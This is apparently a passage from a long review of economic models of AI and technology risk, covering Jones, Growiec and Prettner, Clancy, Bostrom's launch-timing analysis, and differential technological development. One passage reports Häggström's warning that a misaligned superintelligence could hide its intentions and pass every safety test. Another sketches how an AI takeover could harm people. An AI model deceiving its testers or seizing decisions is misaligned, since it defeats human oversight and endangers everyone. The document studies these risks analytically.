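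How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending cannot remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The model's best amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%. These figures don't count future generations. Jones concludes more cautiously that large spending may be worthwhile, and that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

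Jones's central result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, seems too high on his own assumptions. He estimates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, but this spending would total nearly 160% and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure the benefit in years of consumption and the cost in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the units corrected, the central case would justify no spending, and the risk would have to be 10% to justify spending 15.8%.

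Even so, a good safety programme could be worth a great deal. On Jones's valuation of life, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.92%. Nobody knows whether it would, so the case for spending depends mainly on how well safety research works, about which Jones has only assumptions.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

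### A planner who might refuse

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Whether it ends in disaster depends on four probabilities:

- p₁, that such AI arrives
- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start
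- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change

The chance of doom is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄. If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner use such numbers only as illustrations.

If powerful AI never arrives, the economy carries on much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster, but slow human decisions hold it back. Explosive growth is expected only if AI takes over, which could lead to either lasting abundance or disaster.

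They describe several ways a takeover could go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all, or it might meet only some of their needs and neglect others, such as clean water. It might also supply something that seems good but proves deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth could have side effects that build up unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

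The planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and a takeover that brings much faster growth. The results below are for growth of 30% a year after a takeover and a discount rate of 3%.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
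| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The paper's preferred value is γ = 1.5. Its table and summary both give the acceptable risk at that value as 0.28%, and the 0.0028% in one passage is a slip. In another scenario, the yearly risk keeps rising as people grow richer, and a planner with γ = 1.5 would never build the AI.

At γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept an extinction risk of only about 0.001% for 30% growth, far less than the 4.9% Jones's would accept for 10% growth. Their planner discounts the future slightly faster than his, but most of the difference comes from how they value life.

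Jones chooses his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, or about $17 million for an average American. People's choices about dangerous jobs and safety equipment suggest a value nearer $250,000.

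If a year of life were worth six years of consumption in their model too, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths may still prefer the lower figure, but that is a moral judgement, which the study of risk aversion doesn't settle.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay if nobody could stop AI development. Even with γ = 1, which makes people relatively willing to gamble, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure assumes that the payment removes the risk completely and that the world economy is growing at 30% a year. Spending this much on research today would not necessarily remove the risk.

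### The returns to science

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. Scientific progress makes people richer and healthier, but it may help someone engineer a pandemic. If faster science brings a dangerous biological technology a year sooner, people enjoy the benefits a year earlier but face an extra year of danger.

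In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy estimated that each dollar spent on science yields about $70 in benefits. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so making it 10% more productive would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. Clancy oversaw a grant programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy that aimed to produce such gains, so he had a professional interest in the answer.

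He took his risk estimates from a forecasting tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The typical specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.01%.

As a rough estimate, a year of science is worth about $25 trillion at a return of $70 per dollar spent. Suppose that a year's progress brings the danger forward by one year, that the forecast risk is spread evenly over 75 years, and that the average life worldwide is worth $2 million.

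| Whose forecast | Expected loss from one extra year of risk, counting only people alive today | How many times larger the loss from extinction must be to cancel the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $0.02 trillion | About 1,200 |
| Specialists | $2 trillion | About 12 |

On these assumptions, someone who counts only people alive today should welcome faster science whichever forecast is right. Someone who thinks the future lost to extinction would be worth a hundred times as much as everyone alive today should welcome faster science if the superforecasters are right, but oppose it if the specialists are right.

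Clancy reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. The returns to science were strongly positive if he left out the possibility of extinction. Once he included it, the answer depended on whose forecast he used and how much he valued the distant future. In May 2024 he shortened the assumed delay between new science and the deaths it might cause, to match the forecasts more closely. This made the returns much lower, but they were still strongly positive.

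### What competition does to the answer

All of these economists give the decision to one planner, who knows the probabilities and can put a value on what extinction would destroy. Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three risk mainly because γ = 1, and accepts 29% at γ = 2 because Jones assumes that only AI can halve the death rate. Growiec and Prettner's very low limits depend mostly on how highly they value life.

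In reality, many companies and governments make the decision, and each gets most of the benefit of its own AI while everyone shares the danger. Suppose ten equal countries each run an AI that makes their own economy grow by 10% a year and adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of human extinction. The total risk is 2% a year. A planner for the whole world would compare 10% growth with a 2% risk, get a ratio of 5, and never run the AIs.

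But each country controls only its own 0.2% risk. If it counts only its own citizens, it compares 10% growth with that risk, gets a ratio of 50, and goes ahead. With γ = 2, all ten run their AI for about twenty years and together create a 33% chance of extinction. On the scale where wellbeing today is 6, each country's expected value is about 4.6, but a country that refused to take part while the others continued would get only about 4.2.

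These countries know the risk and care about all their citizens, so real decisions could be worse. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads may choose for everyone, and such people seem unusually willing to take risks. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less partly captures this, and in their model lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.28% to 45%. They also expect competition to make an AI takeover more likely, because companies that keep slow human decision-makers would lose business to those that don't.

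Competition also weakens the other conclusions. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to others, so it will spend less than a planner would want. A country that slowed its own biological research would lose many of the gains Clancy describes, but would hardly delay a dangerous discovery if scientists elsewhere carried on. Jones thinks the labs' choices almost certainly leave everyone worse off than they need to be, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research.

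## Delay against risk: Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026

Jones's planner cannot wait for AI to become safer, although most people who call for a pause want time for safety work. Bostrom has published two calculations of the harm done by delay. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people already alive, and found that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon.

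### The cost of delay when future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts by estimating how many people the stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology let ten billion people live around each one, 10²³ people could be alive at once. At a hundred years per life, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

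Bostrom nevertheless concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than fast progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a small fraction of the available time, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the expected total by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own estimate is that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He advises utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, to maximise the chance that people eventually settle space, not the speed at which they do it.

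The title refers to the loss from delaying space settlement, but many writers now use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, according to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*. This shift is natural, since the second loss is the one Bostrom told people to worry about.

His exchange rate applies only to people who give all future years equal weight. At a discount rate of 2% a year, raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% would be worth a delay of about seven months.

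Bostrom's figure of ten million years does not mean that humanity should be willing to wait that long, because it counts only the value of the lost time and leaves out anything else that might go wrong during the delay. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk. A one-point reduction in risk would then justify a delay of only about ten years, a millionth of Bostrom's figure.

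Even in 2003 Bostrom noted that people who give moral weight only to those already alive have a reason to hurry. He returned to that idea in 2026.

### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and stranger questions, such as whether we live in a computer simulation. He compares building superintelligence to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and those chances add up. An operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many years of better health. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

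His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

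(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to two thirds. Even modest gains justify a large risk in this model, but the 97% figure depends on very long lives.

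It also assumes that nothing else could provide them. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same longevity in 30 years, a person with a 2.5% chance of dying each year would have a 47% chance of living to benefit. Life expectancy without superintelligence would then be about 680 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 51%. One reader complained that Bostrom gave no probability for such a breakthrough. Replying to a different comment, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress had been slow.

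### When to stop waiting

People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the danger. Let p be the risk of launching today, k the rate at which research reduces it, and h the yearly chance that something else goes fatally wrong in the meantime. Waiting a little longer cuts the launch risk at a rate of k × p. But it also adds a chance, h × (1 − p), of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first amount is larger than the second. The best moment to launch is therefore when they are equal, which happens at

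p = h ÷ (h + k).

Binder published this rule in 2021, in what Bostrom calls a "minimalist timing model". Binder meant h to be the hazard to humanity as a whole. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

Bostrom's 2026 model uses nearly the same rule, but h is now an individual's annual chance of dying from any cause. He sets it at 2.5%, because a chance of one in 40 corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years.

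An example not found in either of Bostrom's papers shows how much this one change matters. In it, launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year. The hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year, roughly the current figure used by Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance that humanity reaches a safe future | Chance that a person alive today reaches it |
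|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96% | 47% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94% | 22% |

For humanity, h ÷ (h + k) is about 1%, so the best plan is to wait 30 years, while for the individual it is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%, so the best plan is to launch now. People who take these two perspectives can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates 30 years apart. At the present rate, nearly two billion people would die during the wait. Someone who counts future generations accepts those deaths in exchange for 16 more percentage points of safety.

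However, the 2.5% figure is too high for short delays. If 2.5% of the world's population died each year, about 560,000 people would die each day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom gives. The real death rate is about 0.8% a year, because most people are still young and the risk of dying rises steeply with age. If the example used the real rate and let it rise gradually as today's population aged, the best plan for existing people would be to wait roughly ten years. The two views would then differ by about twenty years instead of thirty.

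Binder also pointed out that, under the rule, a government or company that cares mainly about its own survival should accept a higher launch risk, because it faces a higher hazard than humanity does. With a hazard of 1% a year and the same rate of safety progress, it would launch once the risk fell to 9%. If somebody published a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, it might launch straight away, although humanity would do better to wait for 1%. Safety research can therefore increase the danger if it makes the risk seem acceptable to such a government or company while it is still too high for humanity.

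### What moves the date

Bostrom's full rule allows for deaths after a successful launch, and for a discount rate, ρ, on later years of life. If life after the launch is no better than life before it, people should launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k + ρ).

Discounting lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of the centuries people hope to gain more than that of the nearer years they might lose. A higher quality of life has the opposite effect, because each year of waiting is another year without it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait instead, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

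Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year matters less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He models this diminishing value with a curvature of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of consumption. In the simplest case, a choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

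With safety progress of 10% a year, his formulas and tables give the following results.

| What the model includes | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same discount rate, and life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |
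| The same discount rate, life twice as good, and a curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Making life a thousand times as good, rather than ten times, would barely change the last date. With an improvement that large, almost all that matters is living to receive it, so people still have a reason to wait as long as research reduces the risk of the launch faster than they are dying. With the real death rate, the wait in the third row for a starting risk of 20% would be about two years instead of none.

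The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the optimal wait for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress, under the same assumptions as the last row above.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
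| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 46 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months | 1.1 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research is slow but still useful. Very fast research is finished soon, so a long wait is unnecessary. If research is very slow, waiting adds little safety, and people die in the meantime. A pessimist about safety research could therefore recommend an earlier launch than someone who thinks it is going fairly well.

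### Who gains from haste

The best launch date also differs from person to person, and a date that suits a man of ninety would be too risky for his granddaughter. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's rule implies that somebody with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of 50%, while somebody with a 0.2% chance should accept only 2%.

Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worse off, which he argues would usually favour an earlier launch. The poor also have less time to wait, because people in rich countries can expect to live longer, even after allowing for the younger populations of poor countries.

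One view, that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little, would favour delay because the old would have little to gain from a launch, while the young might lose the years they were counting on. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health.

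That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how to weigh their extra centuries against a young person's first seventy years. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's points about ageing and still think it worse for a child to die at ten than for a healthy adult to miss a second century of life.

### Fast to the harbour, slow to the dock

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should reach superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

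His reason is that safety research should go fastest just after the system exists. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can study the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and slower progress after that because researchers will have already solved the easier problems.

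Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is ready. It falls at 90% a year for four months, then 50% a year for twelve months, and after that only 10% a year. A 16-month pause would cut the risk below 5%. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, a person would have only about a 3% chance of dying during the pause. Delay beyond that point would harm existing people more than it helped them.

The case for reaching the capability quickly is more controversial. Suppose that, in the same example, people can either reach it immediately or take five more years, during which the launch risk falls by 10% a year. In both cases they then pause for 16 months.

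| | Capability reached now | Capability reached in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk after the pause | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Chance that a person alive today reaches a safe future (death rate of 2.5%) | 92% | 83% |
| Chance that humanity reaches a safe future (hazard of 0.1%) | 95% | 97% |

The faster path is better for existing people, though by a smaller margin at the real death rate, while the slower path is better for humanity. So the advice to pause before deployment holds on both views, but the advice to hurry until that pause depends on counting only people who are already alive.

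The best length for the pause could change with conditions during it. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence might help people make bioweapons or set off a major war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. An effective treatment for ageing would be a reason to extend it. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years at about the same personal risk as waiting less than ten years today.

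Testing could also make the wait depend on evidence instead of a fixed date. In Bostrom's model of testing, the initial launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. If safety doesn't improve between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Developers should therefore launch soon if the system passes several tests, and keep working on it if it fails repeatedly.

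The calculation works only if a system behaves in tests as it would after release. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to hide its intentions from the people examining it. Such a system might pass every test, which would make its developers more confident without making the world any safer.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

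Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks today's leads are only a few months. A pause by governments could last longer, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent. He puts no probabilities on any of these failures, so his list is a good guide for designing a pause but not for deciding whether to attempt one.

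### Objections and replies

Most of the paper's critics object that it counts only people who already exist, but one reader attacked the figure of 97%. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. The reader pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous.

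Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when launching is acceptable. It does not account for how gains and losses are distributed, and he built the later models partly to include some of what it leaves out. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everybody had an equal chance.

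This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% gamble, but the optimal launch in the later models can still carry a large risk. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his basic timing model has us wait nearly nine years and then launch at a risk of 32%. The reader's stronger point was that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 32% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 32% of people, because survivors could rebuild.

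Bostrom's critics also say that existing people care about more than their own years of life. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy left out the patient's own preferences.

Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He says that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, but love for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and the two may roughly cancel. He thinks AI might help people understand their world better. In his view, the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. As for the patient, he replied that one can work out the consequences of an operation without deciding who should have the final say.

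His point about parents and children is fair for living relatives, but it doesn't cover people's hopes for descendants not yet born, and even a modest concern for them changes the answer greatly. One reader recalculated the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case above, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best launch date for purely selfish people gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. Giving up 77 of those years would allow a wait of nearly 22 years instead of nine, and the launch risk would fall from 32% to 16%.

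How much people care about the distant future is harder to say. Another commenter doubted that they care very much, citing falling birth rates and politics that deals almost entirely with people alive now. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Both can be right, because people may care little about each future person and still be horrified that there might be none.

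The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more worried about how others will use the argument. Bostrom says that he is examining only one ethical view. Häggström regards this as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions while disowning them. He fears that policymakers will cite the calculations to justify haste, and that the paper will encourage Amodei in particular to press ahead. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

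Kulveit had likewise predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for speeding up. Bostrom answered, "That is plausible," and said that he was no good at keeping his writing on message. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But its most memorable lines, about surgery and harbours, are in the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution carried that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

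Häggström's point about consent also exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, but a company that launches a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including many who would have preferred to wait.

In the same discussion, Bostrom said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own final position. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it's useful to study one part at a time. He had planned to work out the best date from the impersonal view as well, but left that for future work, which he says may never be done. In his 2003 paper, he argued that anyone who counts future generations should put safety before speed, but he didn't say how long they should wait.

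## Speeding protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones

Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026 concern the timing of one great change, but in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) he had already proposed a policy for technology in general. Under this policy, called differential technological development, people would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

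He reasoned that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, because somebody would ignore it. But people can affect how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which arrives first.

### How order changes the total risk

Suppose scientists will invent both an easy way to make pathogens and a defence that stops most pandemics, one in ten years and the other in forty. The pathogen technology adds 0.2% a year to the hazard rate without the defence and 0.02% a year with it. The two possible orders compare as follows over the next hundred years.

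| | Pathogen technology first | Defence first |
|---|---|---|
| Years of danger without a defence | 30 | 0 |
| Years of danger with a defence | 60 | 60 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.072 | 0.012 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6.9% | 1.2% |

In both columns the world has the same two technologies from year 40, so the difference comes entirely from the thirty years without a defence. Delaying the pathogen technology by ten years would shorten that gap by a third, as would developing the defence ten years sooner. Doubling the speed of all technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, would halve the gap but not close it.

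In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg looks for similar cases in history. He sees no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the huge pandemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, where some people might already live beyond the reach of a nuclear war. But vaccines would have saved the people of the Americas only if they had them too, and a world with rockets would have had missiles ready to carry its first atomic bombs.

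*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that people may want a technology later to change the order in which technologies arrive, to make change more gradual, or simply to keep it further away. A delay that leaves the order unchanged could still help for the last two reasons, but it would not shorten the gap in the table.

### Kinds of protective technology

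In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's suggestion into advice for governments, companies and research funders. Their forum post about the paper, which has the same title, defines one kind of technology that increases risk and three kinds that reduce it.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Experiments that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
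| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology itself | Locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying its source | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Safety technologies can fail if people add them late. Sandberg reports that the American armed forces resented the locks on their nuclear weapons, took years to install them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

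Solar power is Sandberg's best evidence that people can deliberately speed up a safer technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Early buyers therefore helped make later panels cheaper. Sandberg thinks solar power is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

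But people want to buy solar power, whereas few will pay for protection against a pandemic that has not happened. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) considers taxing risky technologies as one remedy. The revenue could fund investment in protective ones.

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the published version of the 2022 paper, renames the idea but keeps the same three kinds of protection. It concludes that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and change its timing.

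### Accelerate everything, or defence first?

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, an American investor whose firm invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It is the best-known statement of general accelerationism, the view that people should speed up all technology. Andreessen argued that technology is the main source of growth and of better lives. He wrote that holding back AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder", and he listed talk of existential risk among the ideas that demoralise society.

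Andreessen is right that delay leads to deaths, as Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day shows. But in his manifesto he doesn't weigh those deaths against any chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a better argument for his conclusion, because they at least add up the risks on both sides in their model.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied a month later in "My techno-optimism". He agreed that most technology has been very good for people and that delay is costly, but thought that AI might be an exception. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, which would speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers. He had four fields in mind:

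- physical protection on a large scale, such as resilient infrastructure
- protection against disease, such as clean indoor air and vaccines
- computer security
- tools that help people judge whether information is true

Buterin also wanted defences that spread power widely. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped its people stay independent without a strong central ruler. Bostrom, by contrast, was recommending vigorous work on surveillance as early as 2002. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

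Defensive technologies may not be ready in time, however. In January 2025 Buterin, the leading advocate of speeding them up, also suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

### Telling protection from danger

Bostrom's and Buterin's policies work only if people can tell in advance which technologies will protect them. Sandberg gives examples of people misjudging technologies. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

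A safer substitute can bring a new danger. Nielsen recalls that refrigerators once used ammonia, which is poisonous when it leaks, and that manufacturers replaced it with CFCs. CFCs were much safer in a kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer, so people needed substitutes for them too.

Sandberg replies that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects well enough. Physicists knew that atomic bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People can also learn as they go when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He expects the approach to work worst for technologies with many uses, which makes general AI a hard case.

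A protective technology that works as intended may still help an attacker. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Similarly, an army could vaccinate its own side before spreading a disease. Nielsen still considers vaccines clearly protective overall, but he thinks funders should have independent people regularly reassess such judgements.

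Some protections also depend on the technology they protect against. Vaccine developers order synthetic DNA, as an attacker might, so slowing all DNA synthesis would slow both. Better screening of orders hinders the attacker far more than the vaccine developer.

The greatest disagreement is over superintelligence. Bostrom included it in his 2002 list of technologies to promote, arguing that people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help them with other dangers. His main example of another danger was nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which he feared could produce self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, but he finds it plausible that humanity will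 need superintelligence to develop other protections.

### Rivals, bans and the completion conjecture

Slowing a technology is usually harder than speeding one up, because everyone who could develop it has to hold back. Suppose ten laboratories consider a dangerous project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 89%. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse".

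Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favours protective work. If ten funders consider a good project and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is about one in ten million. He also expects less political resistance to new funding than to bans.

Rivals may go ahead even when they see the danger, like the ten countries in the earlier example that each ran their own AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes competition between AI companies as a similar problem. As a partial answer, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But a company can easily persuade itself that its rival is not close or careful enough for the promise to apply.

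Even if rivals hold back, they may only delay the technology. According to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable calculating machine in the nineteenth century, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

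The history of bans gives the conjecture some support. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he reviews was fully effective. American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy, and decades of drug laws have reduced scientific research on drugs more than drug use. Bans have worked better when a technology needs large, visible facilities, or when few people want it. For example, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

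Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also argues that even without a legal ban, public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

The value of a ban that some groups evade depends on how long it needs to delay the technology. Suppose twenty groups are trying to develop a dangerous technology, each with a 5% chance of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 64%. If a ban stops eighteen of the groups, that chance falls to about 10%. Over thirty years, however, the chance that at least one of the remaining two succeeds is 95%. The ban would be very useful if a defence were five years away, but nearly useless if no defence were possible.

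So the conjecture doesn't refute differential development, which concerns when and in what order technologies arrive. It does mean that delay achieves little unless protective work is done in the meantime. Enforcing a watertight ban might also do terrible harm. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that if a country refused to control nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other countries would be justified in using force, even pre-emptively.

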